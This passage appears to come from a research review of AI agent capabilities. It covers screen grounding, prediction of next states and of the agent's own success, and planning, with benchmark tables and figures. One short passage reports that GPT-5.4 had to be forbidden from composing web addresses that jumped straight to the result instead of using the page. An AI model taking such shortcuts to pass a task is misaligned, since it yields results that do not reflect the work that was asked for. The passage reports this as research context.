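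*MHVF* (2026) collects published scores on this test. Among the early ones, the model OS-Atlas-7B reached 31.0% to 40.2% with various methods of narrowing the search area, and 48.1% when OpenAI's GPT-4o planned where to look. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, reached 87.9% with a method that crops the screenshot in stages. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) reports a top score of 92.7%, for GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 48.1% to 92.7% cuts the number of missed targets from about 820 to about 115.

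Smaller differences between published scores can be meaningless because the test set-up affects scores so much. *BiGrounder* (2026) reports a score of 64.5% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, while *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) reports 31.7% for the same model. That gap is larger than most of the improvements reported in this field.

Agents have also improved at completing whole tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the officially checked version of the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Fable 5 worked from the screen alone, without a text description of the interface or the ability to act by writing code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 203 of CUADebug's 361 OSWorld tasks, or 56%, with half as many steps allowed as Fable 5.

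The failure rate fell from 44% to 14% between those two results. Perception and grounding errors had caused at least 10% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's runs to fail. These visual errors probably became rarer, because otherwise they would make up most of Fable 5's remaining failures, which would be surprising given the ScreenSpot-Pro results. The totals alone do not prove this, since a 10% rate of visual failures would still fit within the 14%.

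### A closer look

Much of the improvement comes from enlarging the relevant part of the screen for the model. In Phoulady and Phoulady's two-pass method, the model first picks a point on the full screenshot. Software then crops a region around that point, half the screen's width and half its height, and the model picks again on the enlarged view. This raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of Indeed-UI-32B, an open grounding model, from 73.69% to 82.67%.

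A second look at a higher-resolution crop corrected 184 wrong answers but made 42 correct ones wrong. Cropping can cut off the toolbar or panel that shows which of several similar icons is the right one.

Their system treats disagreement between the two looks as a warning. If the first and second points differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, it accepts the second. Otherwise it consults another model and, if necessary, runs a final pass on a wider crop. Of the 1,191 answers it accepted immediately, 9.8% were wrong, compared with 40.3% of the first model's answers in the other 390 cases. The whole procedure scored 85.33%, the highest on the official leaderboard, which does not include the scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 117 of the 232 remaining misses, both looks had agreed on the same wrong place, so the system had no warning of the error.

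Weaker models gain more from a closer view. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes a method that lets a model choose which parts of the screen to inspect. It raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by 25.2 points and that of its successor, Qwen3-VL, which started twice as high, by 13.9. Icons in computer-aided design software remained difficult for Qwen3-VL, which located 14.1% of them from a single view and 40.6% with inspection.

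### Training on interfaces

Training on interface data can also have a large effect. *AutoGUIWorld* trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on simulated computer sessions with screens made by an image generator. The model's ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 31.7% to 57.1%. Accuracy on text targets rose from 41.2% to 72.0%, which halved the misses, while accuracy on icons rose from 16.2% to 32.9%, which removed only about a fifth of them. Icons may improve less because a model can read a text label but often has to know already what an icon means.

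The size of the training gain depends on the starting point. *BiGrounder* further trained the same base model on 100,000 examples and then applied reinforcement learning, and the score rose from 64.5% to 65.3%. The two training methods differ, but *AutoGUIWorld* also had more room for improvement, because the model scored 31.7% in its set-up before training. Some of the 25-point gain in *AutoGUIWorld* may come from the model learning to work in that set-up rather than from better perception.

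Increasing model size also helps, though less than a closer look did in some of the experiments above. In *Seg2Click* (2026), using the same training recipe on a model with 9 billion parameters instead of 0.8 billion added 10.94 points, or 173 correct clicks.

Interface training also improves performance on whole tasks. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained small web agents on successful runs by GPT-5.4. Their 9-billion-parameter model completed 63.4% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on popular websites, 29.3 points more than its predecessor. Because the base model and the data both changed, and the score covers planning as well as vision, the result does not show how much of the gain came from better grounding.

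### Avoiding the picture

Agents avoid visual errors most reliably when they don't depend on images. Many programs and web pages provide an accessibility tree, a structured text list of buttons, fields and labels originally meant for screen readers. An agent can use this tree to select an element by its identifier instead of its coordinates. An agent with a command line can rename a file without finding its icon.

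Capable models take such shortcuts readily. Awadallah and colleagues had to forbid GPT-5.4 from composing elaborate web addresses that led straight to the result, because smaller models trained on those runs would have learned nothing about using the page. Grounding errors can therefore fall because agents locate elements on the screen more accurately or because they need to locate them less often. The difference matters for software that provides neither a usable tree nor a command line, where an agent would need the skill it has been avoiding.

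### When the click is right and the item is wrong

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows how agents fail visually when hitting the right target on the screen is no longer the difficulty. The agents use simulated versions of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps, and they receive an accessibility tree as well as the screenshot. The requests come from a person wearing a camera, who might ask for "one like this". The same 200 tasks appear in three settings. In the first, called Computer-Use, the agent gets the full requirements as text. In the second, it gets the complete first-person video before it starts. In the third, the video arrives during the task, eight seconds per step, and the person may change the request.

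Six models averaged 86.1% with text, 64.2% with the video in advance and 63.4% with live video. Chen and colleagues classified each failure by four of these models according to the earliest uncorrected error that contributed to it. "Linking" means choosing an item on the page that conflicts with the request, such as a seven-minute video when the limit is five. "Intent" means settling on one reading of an ambiguous request, or following a request after it has changed. "Perception" covers visual details that the video contradicts. In the table, the stronger pair is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the weaker is Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-27B.

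| Setting | Models | Labelled failures | Linking | Intent | Perception | Carrying out or checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Stronger pair | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Text | Weaker pair | 69 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Video in advance | Stronger pair | 70 | 12 | 34 | 16 | 8 |
| Video in advance | Weaker pair | 192 | 99 | 69 | 17 | 7 |
| Live video | Stronger pair | 70 | 17 | 32 | 11 | 10 |
| Live video | Weaker pair | 190 | 95 | 59 | 22 | 14 |

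Linking errors account for 74 of the 82 labelled failures in the text setting, or 90.2%. Kimi and Qwen, the weaker pair, produced 67 of the 74, so the figure mostly describes them. We can learn little from the absence of perception errors in that setting, because the category concerns the first-person video, which the text setting doesn't include.

Each pair made 400 runs per setting, so their error rates can be compared. In the text setting, linking errors ended 17% of the weaker pair's runs and 2% of the stronger pair's. About a quarter of all failures across the three settings have no label, but this cannot explain the difference, because the stronger pair's linking-error rate would be only 7% even if all its unlabelled failures were linking errors.

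With video, intent errors are the most common kind for the two stronger models, Terra and DeepSeek, while linking errors remain the most common for Kimi and Qwen. With live video, intent errors ended 8% of the stronger pair's runs and 15% of the weaker pair's. The gap in linking errors was wider, at 4% against 24%, so intent errors make up a larger share of the stronger pair's errors.

Some intent errors also don't show up in success rates. In one task the wearer wants the candy "right next to" a blue bag, but there is a different candy on each side. Terra asked which one the wearer meant. Gemini, Doubao and DeepSeek guessed correctly and passed. Chen and colleagues checked 78 successful live runs and found that in 69 the agent made its final choice while the request could still be read in at least two ways.

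### Harder pictures and moving ones

Some of the remaining errors on still screens have causes other than small targets. UI-Vision, another grounding test, includes instructions that identify an element by its function or position. The best configuration that Phoulady and Phoulady tested scored 72.28%. For Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models in that configuration, a second, zoomed-in look added 3.7 points on this test, compared with nine for Indeed-UI-32B on ScreenSpot-Pro. Magnification does little when a model already detects every icon clearly but fails to match the instruction to the right one. These are open models of moderate size, so a frontier model may do considerably better.

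Robots and wearable assistants have to interpret video, and general capability is a poor guide to how well a model does this. When models received the video in advance, perception errors ended 14 of DeepSeek's 200 runs, compared with 8 for Kimi, 9 for Qwen and 2 for Terra, although DeepSeek completed far more tasks than Kimi or Qwen. An AI model assigned most of these error labels, and *OSReward*'s findings about such judges suggest that all four counts may be too low.

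These results suggest that perception errors are becoming less common and changing in kind. Even on crowded professional screens, the best models now find a named control about nine times in ten. The remaining errors are more often about which item is meant, or whether something has changed, than about where an item is.

Chen and colleagues tested the second of these directly on 30 tasks in which the scene changes while the request stays the same. In half of the tasks, the new footage shows that an earlier choice was wrong. They ran each task with the video alone, with an alert that the scene had changed, and with the alert plus an accurate written description of the scene, which gives the agent the correct output of the perception stage.

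| Model | Video alone | With alert | With alert and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 25 of 30 | 26 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 13 of 30 | 15 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 of 30 | 8 | 9 |

DeepSeek gained the most, with four more tasks completed. Two of those gains came from the alert alone, which suggests that it had been overlooking changes it could see. The description also caused some new errors, because DeepSeek sometimes chose an object that had just come into view instead of the one the person had asked for. Kimi still failed 21 of the 30 tasks even with the scene described in words, so better vision would have fixed very little for that model.

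## Prediction: foreseeing what an action will lead to

An agent that reads the screen correctly still has to anticipate what its next action will do. It may need to predict three different things:

- **The next state of its environment.** The booking agent expects the "flexible" option to make the fare refundable.
- **The behaviour of others.** It expects seats to remain on sale while it compares prices, which depends on what other travellers do.
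- **Its own chance of success.** It expects to finish the booking without the traveller's help.

Error analyses seldom count prediction errors, because a wrong forecast and a bad plan look the same in a log. A typical case comes from an older benchmark, *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested 18 language models on household tasks in the simulators VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. In BEHAVIOR, 36% of the action sequences that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote lacked a necessary step, such as opening a closed box before taking something out of it. The sequence alone does not show whether the model forgot the step, which is a planning error, or expected the action to work with the box closed, which is a prediction error.

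Researchers can distinguish prediction errors from decision errors by asking a model for its forecast as well as its decision. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose contracts that a model had an even chance of being able to do, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Before each decision, the model stated its probability of success. The models' decisions were close to rational given these probabilities, but the probabilities were too high, so the models accepted contracts they could not complete. Without the stated probabilities, researchers might have attributed these mistakes to a willingness to take risks.

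Evidence about prediction therefore has to come from direct tests, and these give different answers for the three kinds.

### The next state

*Embodied Agent Interface* includes an early test of whether models can predict what actions do. For each action that a task requires, such as soaking a rag, the model lists what must be true before the action and what will be true after it. The F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), measures how well these conditions match a list written by human experts. P is the fraction of the model's conditions that are on the experts' list, and R is the fraction of the experts' conditions that the model includes. Li, Zhao and colleagues also gave the model's conditions to a conventional planning program and counted how often it found a plan.

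| Model | F1, VirtualHome | F1, BEHAVIOR | Plan found, VirtualHome | Plan found, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.9% | 35.0% | 28.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.4% | 55.1% | 12.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.1% | 45.8% | 91.9% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 67.9% | 80.5% | 82.0% |
| o1-preview | 48.0% | 69.5% | 72.4% | 89.0% |

The larger Llama model stated the rules much more accurately than the smaller one, yet in VirtualHome its rules led to a plan less often. Finding a plan is a poor measure of foresight, because a planner can find one more easily when the model omits a precondition. This may explain how Gemini 1.5 Pro's rules led to a plan 91.9% of the time with an F1 score of only 34.1%. Li, Zhao and colleagues warn that such plans may not work in the actual environment. They also found relations between objects harder to predict than the states of single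 objects. In BEHAVIOR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score was 78.8% for object states and 58.6% for spatial relations.

Later studies test specific forecasts. The model is given the history of a run and the next action, and predicts what the environment will return. A model used this way is called a world model. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose models with small open models they had trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the environment's response exactly.

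| Model | ALFWorld (household) | SciWorld (science experiments) | TextWorld (text games) | WebShop (online shop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no examples | 45.2% | 40.7% | 0.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, three examples | 63.8% | 56.3% | 11.4% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% |
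| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on recorded runs | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

GPT-5 completed 51% of WebShop tasks, compared with 6% for GPT-4o mini. Without examples, though, it predicted the next state less accurately than GPT-4o mini in three of the four environments. Much of this is probably due to how the predictions were worded. Adding three examples nearly doubled GPT-5's household score, and so few examples can't teach a model much about how a kitchen works, but they do show how the environment phrases its replies. The scores therefore understate how well general-purpose models can predict what an action will lead to.

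Even so, a model with 7 billion parameters beat all of them once it had been trained on the environment in question. Among trained models, about 1.5 billion parameters were enough for the three rule-governed worlds, while accuracy in the shop and in a collection of software tools kept rising with model size. The shop and the tools also needed more data. Accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 recorded runs in the rule-governed worlds and 70,000 in the shop, and was still rising at 160,000 examples for the tools.

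### Several steps ahead

Small errors accumulate when a model builds each forecast on the previous one. If each step is right with probability p and errors are independent, all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. Over ten steps, the trained model's 98.6% accuracy in SciWorld would fall to 87%, and its 79.1% in WebShop would fall to about 10%. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, makes the same point about single-step accuracy and notes that language models have particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes in the environment that the agent did not cause.

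Li, Wang and colleagues measured the accumulated error by letting agents complete whole tasks in the simulated environment and then replaying the same actions in the real one. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' normal success rate. The ratio averaged 0.96 in the household, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in the text games and 0.67 in the shop.

The shop's 0.67 is well above what we would expect from compounding, presumably because many wrong details on a page don't affect the purchase. Most of the shortfall came from the search results, which the model had to invent. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A bigger model would not fix this kind of error, because an agent can't work out a shop's stock from general knowledge and has to look it up.

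Most agents observe the result of every step, so they rarely need a long forecast except before a step they can't undo. In WebShop, the purchase ends the task, so Li, Wang and colleagues had agents simulate it first with a trained world model and buy only if the model predicted success. With up to four such checks, the success rate rose from 17.7% to 27.1% for GPT-4 Turbo, from 51.0% to 53.8% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 65% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With up to 50 checks, the gains for GPT-5 and Claude were one point or less.

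This resembles the experiment in which researchers supply a stage's correct output, except that the forecasts supplied here were often wrong. GPT-5 and Claude may have gained little because they already foresaw the result of most purchases, or because the simulator wasn't good enough to correct them.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a way to train agents to predict the next state in a simulated household and in conversations, where the next state is a simulated user's reply. The trained model predicts the meaning of the next state without trying to reproduce details such as item numbers. It considers several plausible replies before predicting what a user will say.

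### Other road users

Driving constantly depends on such forecasts, and Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has measured how they improve with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven levels of computing power. They used data from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers.

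The models don't receive camera images. They get the output of perception: the positions, speeds and sizes of road users over the past five seconds, along with the shape of the road and the traffic lights. From this they predict how eight road users, which can include the car itself, will move over the next 11 seconds. The loss L measures forecasting error, and it is high when a model gave a low probability to what actually happened. For the best model at each level of computing power C, the loss closely followed

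L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞,

where b is negative. The term aCᵇ shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in computing power, and L∞ does not shrink at all. If ten times the computing power halved the first term, a hundred times would leave a quarter of it, and L∞ would be unchanged. To use extra computing power well, developers have to enlarge both the model and the data. The fitted exponents imply that ten times the power calls for about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many training examples.

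L∞, the part of the loss that scaling does not remove, matters most for which errors persist. Part of it may be real uncertainty, since no model can predict with certainty what a pedestrian will do before the pedestrian has decided. But Baniodeh and colleagues also list causes that could be fixed, including too little data, overlapping training examples and details lost between the perception system and the forecasting model. In the last case, a limit of perception would appear as a prediction error.

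Models with lower forecasting error also drove better in simulation. After a short extra round of training to follow a route, each model drove through 30-second scenes in which some of the other road users reacted to it. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. As computing power increased, the number of failures fell along the same kind of curve as the loss.

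Earlier studies often found that forecasting accuracy was a poor guide to driving performance. They compared models with different designs, whereas Baniodeh and colleagues kept the design fixed and changed only the scale, which makes their result more convincing. But their result doesn't isolate prediction, because the same network forecasts and plans, and scale may have improved both. The experiments also cover only a little more than a hundredfold range of computing power. Baniodeh and colleagues caution against treating the fit for distance errors as a law, and a parabola matched those points better. Simulated failures are also a different measure from crashes on public roads.

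Using more computing power when running a model also helped. The researchers drew between 8 and 1,024 possible futures from one and sorted them into six groups. With enough samples, a small model could match a larger one, but the gains tapered off, and beyond a certain point switching to the larger model took less computing power for the same improvement.

### Events in the world

Forecasting contests test prediction over weeks or months, on questions about politics, business and technology. AI systems improved at these very quickly in 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for each season tested. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

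| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap was 20 points and had been widening, so extending the trend in mid-2025 would have given a badly wrong forecast. Individual professionals still have an edge. Four beat every bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

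Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. On August 20, a bot was in first place and a human in second, according to the leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). By the end of the contest in September, AI systems held the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI system had won it before. On ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July that models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

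The underlying models only partly explain the results, because most of the leading entrants are specialised systems with scaffolds built for forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind these specialised systems. The number of bots on a team also matters. All 274 bots combined scored −12.08 in the summer, far below the ten best.

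Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen, but an agent also has to predict what will happen if it takes a particular action and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the open questions, with the example of how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. They are hard to score because only one of the two futures occurs. Success at Metaculus is therefore encouraging but indirect evidence that agents can foresee the results of their own choices.

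### Its own chance of success

Early results on self-prediction were promising. Anthropic's 2022 study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among the tasks it gives an 80% chance, about 80% succeed. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. This worked well, but the predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

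Agents are much worse at predicting whether they will succeed at long tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. One copy of a model did each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The table compares the average estimates with the results.

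| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, by almost the same amount in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. The drop therefore did little to predict the outcome, though it looks like learning from experience. Once the second copy saw the finished work, its confidence went back up.

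An agent also has to tell the tasks it can do from those it can't. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Before starting work, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.64, GPT-5.2-Codex 0.62 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.53. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to separate hard tasks from easy ones. With only 100 tasks, none of these scores is clearly better than guessing.

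All three models scored slightly lower after seeing the finished work than before it began, although the differences could be chance. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly warned that the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find. After reading a solution that looked plausible but failed, the second copy raised the estimate to 82%.

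It is important to distinguish calibration from AUROC when comparing weaker and stronger models, because calibration can improve simply because a model completes more tasks. Suppose a model puts its chance of success at 75% on every task. If it completes 35% of them, it is overconfident by 40 points. If a later version completes 75% with the same estimates, it is perfectly calibrated on average. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because the estimates don't distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail.

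Barkan and colleagues tested both measures on 1,140 short Python tasks, with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. Newer and larger Llama and GPT models were generally no better than older and smaller ones. Claude models improved on both measures as they became more capable, but most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

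On longer programming tasks, only four of the ten models tested judged their success significantly better after finishing than at the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4.5. In the later study, a separate copy of the model judged the work in progress and was prompted to look for signs of confusion, which may explain the difference. Models that reason at length did no better than those that don't. Both studies predate the current generation of models, which may do better.

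Overconfidence is easy to correct without changing the model. Kaddour and colleagues used a standard statistical adjustment to cut the average calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's post-task estimates from 42 points to 1. The adjustment lowers the estimates but keeps their order, so the model still can't tell which tasks it fails.

Further training may help agents predict their own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents that state their confidence at every step during reinforcement learning. The training already runs each task several times and records which runs succeed, so agents can learn to judge their confidence from those results without collecting more data. In several environments, this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early sign of whether the run would succeed.

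## Planning: choosing the steps

An agent can read the page correctly, know what every button does and still choose the wrong steps. To plan the flight to Lisbon, it has to do six things:

- **Understand the goal.** The traveller wants a ticket, not a list of fares.
- **Cover every subtask.** A booking includes passenger details and payment as well as the choice of flight.
- **Respect the constraints.** The fare has to be refundable and the flight has to leave on Friday.
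- **Put the steps in a workable order.** The agent has to check the refund conditions before it pays.
- **Choose suitable tools.** A flight-status service can't sell a ticket.
- **Recognise an impossible task.** If no airline sells a refundable fare for Friday, the agent should tell the traveller and buy nothing.

Newer models have improved at these by very different amounts.

### Plans written in one go

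*Agent Planning Benchmark* provides the clearest evidence because it reports the rate of each error among all plans, not only its share of the failures. It contains 4,209 cases from 22 domains. In 1,109 of them, a model receives a request and a set of tools and writes the whole plan, including every tool call, before any tool runs. In another 900, it receives a partly finished run with the tools' outputs and chooses the next one to three actions. The rest add irrelevant tools (1,500 cases), a broken tool (300) or an impossible task (400).

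An AI judge checks each plan against the requirements and can mark several kinds of error in the same plan. The model never carries out its plan, so a misplaced click can't affect the score. The benchmark covers 12 models, and the table shows results for five of them on plans written in one go.

| Percentage of all plans | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL 30B | Qwen3-VL 32B | Qwen3-VL 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
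| Misunderstood the goal | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Left out part of the task | 33.5 | 2.9 | 26.3 | 17.0 | 17.8 |
| Violated a constraint | 43.7 | 16.4 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 44.6 |
| Logic error, such as a wrong order | 36.4 | 6.3 | 38.1 | 28.5 | 32.7 |
| Misunderstood a tool | 15.2 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Invented facts or results | 9.3 | 3.8 | 32.8 | 24.6 | 25.5 |
| Correct plans | 19.5 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 22.5 | 21.8 |

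Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, incomplete plans became about twelve times rarer and logic errors about six times rarer. Constraint violations fell by less than two thirds and are GPT-5's most common error by a wide margin. They are also the most common error for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (24.4%) and Gemini 3 Pro (16.7%). One likely reason is that a model can find a missing subtask by comparing its plan with the request, whereas any step in the plan can break a constraint. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

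The gains are smaller when models plan step by step. GPT-4o chose correctly in 57.6% of those cases and GPT-5 in 77.4%, while logic errors fell from 31.3% to 16.3%. Seeing tool outputs helps GPT-4o a great deal, so GPT-5's advantage is largest when the model must plan every step in advance.

A much better plan may improve the result only slightly. In a separate experiment, models wrote a plan, revised it after a critique by Gemini 3 Pro, and carried out both versions. On the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, the proportion of GPT-4o's plans judged correct rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, but its average reward for completed tasks rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. Either many of the corrected flaws would not have affected the result, or the agent failed for other reasons while carrying out the better plan.

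### Larger models and longer lists of tools

GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in its training, its use of thinking, and perhaps its size, which OpenAI doesn't publish. The open Qwen3-VL models give a better idea of the effect of size. From the 30-billion-parameter model to the 235-billion-parameter one, the share of correct plans doubled from 10.7% to 21.8%, while constraint violations fell only from 50.0% to 44.6%.

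The 32-billion-parameter model did as well as the 235-billion one. The 32-billion model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every word, while the 235-billion model uses only 22 billion at a time and the 30-billion model only 3 billion. The number of parameters in use may therefore matter more than the total. None of the three comes near GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-5's advantage comes mostly from training and thinking.

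Irrelevant tools are a problem even for strong models. The researchers compared results on the same tasks with and without two to ten extra tools that resembled the useful ones but did not help.

| Correct plans, written in one go | Normal tools | With irrelevant tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 55.4% | −22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 67.0% | −12.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2% | 69.9% | −7.3 |
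| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 21.4% | −5.3 |

GPT-4o lost the fewest points, but it also started with the lowest score. It lost 20% of its correct plans, while GPT-5 lost 28%. Gemini 3 Pro started level with GPT-5 and lost a third as many points, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more prone to this weakness. An engineer can also reduce it without a better model, by offering fewer tools or having the agent plan as it goes. When GPT-5 chose its actions step by step, irrelevant tools lowered its score by only 6.7 points.

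*VitaBench* (2025) shows a similar drop in success on simulated tasks involving food delivery, shops and travel booking. The best success rate was 48.3% on tasks within one domain and 30.0% on tasks that combined domains and offered 66 tools. The combined tasks also involve more goals, so the number of tools explains only part of the drop.

### Getting the numbers right

Many practical planning problems mostly involve fitting people, times and resources together. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 467 such problems, including staff rosters, delivery routes and emergency responses. Each problem contains all the necessary information, and the model solves it without tools. A judge model then compares the plan with a checklist.

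GPT-5.4, with its thinking at the highest setting, satisfied an average of 92.35% of the items on a checklist but produced a fully correct plan only 63.17% of the time. Zhao and colleagues interpret this gap as a failure to combine locally correct decisions into a consistent plan. But part of the gap comes from the compounding of errors, which also affects long forecasts. If each item had an independent 92.35% chance of being right, six items would all be right only 62% of the time.

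Wrong calculations or assignments, such as giving one nurse two shifts at once, made up 60.9% to 83.5% of each analysed model's classified failures. Multiplying each share by the model's failure rate gives a rough rate for these errors. The true rates may be somewhat lower because the shares leave out refusals and blank answers.

| Model | Failed plans | Wrong calculation or assignment: share | Rate | Omitted constraint: share | Rate |
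|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest setting | 37% | 65.5% | 24% | 15.1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 60.9% | 28% | 19.9% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 73.2% | 49% | 11.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 88% | 75.7% | 67% | 12.0% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.7% | 83.5% | 83% | 4.2% | 4% |

Wrong calculations make up a similar share of failures across models, but their rate falls from 83% to 24%. The rate of omitted constraints shows no such trend. This may be because each failed plan gets only one label, so Qwen3-32B's many miscalculations can hide constraints it also omitted.

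Further training helps with this kind of planning. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 of their problems. The share of its plans that were fully correct on TravelPlanner, a separate benchmark, rose from 28.9% to 46.9%. Training on a similar number of problems written by people raised it only to 33.9%. The researchers had favoured problems with a clear best answer, which probably made the reward more informative.

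An agent with access to a computer can also do arithmetic by running a program. *COCOABENCH* (2026) tests agents on 153 tasks that combine vision, web search and coding. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.4 completed 36.6% of them and Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, completed 11.8%. Coding tools accounted for 64.0% of GPT-5.4's tool calls and 26.4% of Kimi's. GPT-5.4's heavier use of code may have prevented some calculation errors, although a stronger model would probably have done better anyway.

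An AI judge classified the failures. Faulty reasoning, answers in the wrong format, endless loops and missed visual details were more common among Kimi's failures than among GPT-5.4's. Kimi also failed more tasks overall, so these errors were more common across all its runs too. *COCOABENCH* counts format errors as planning errors because the agent has lost track of an instruction, but other studies might well call them execution errors.

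### Whether language models can plan

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models cannot produce reliable plans or check them on their own. They proposed using language models to suggest plans and separate programs to verify them.

Kambhampati and colleagues' best argument comes from Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging towers of blocks. Researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names but kept the rules the same. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it uses only the rules. With no worked example in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of the original puzzles and GPT-4o solved 35.5%, but neither solved any of the renamed ones. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably recalling plans that resembled their training data.

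That was a good test, and newer models pass it. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They then disguised a copy of each problem by replacing all the names with random strings. A program checked every plan, and the conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

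| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |

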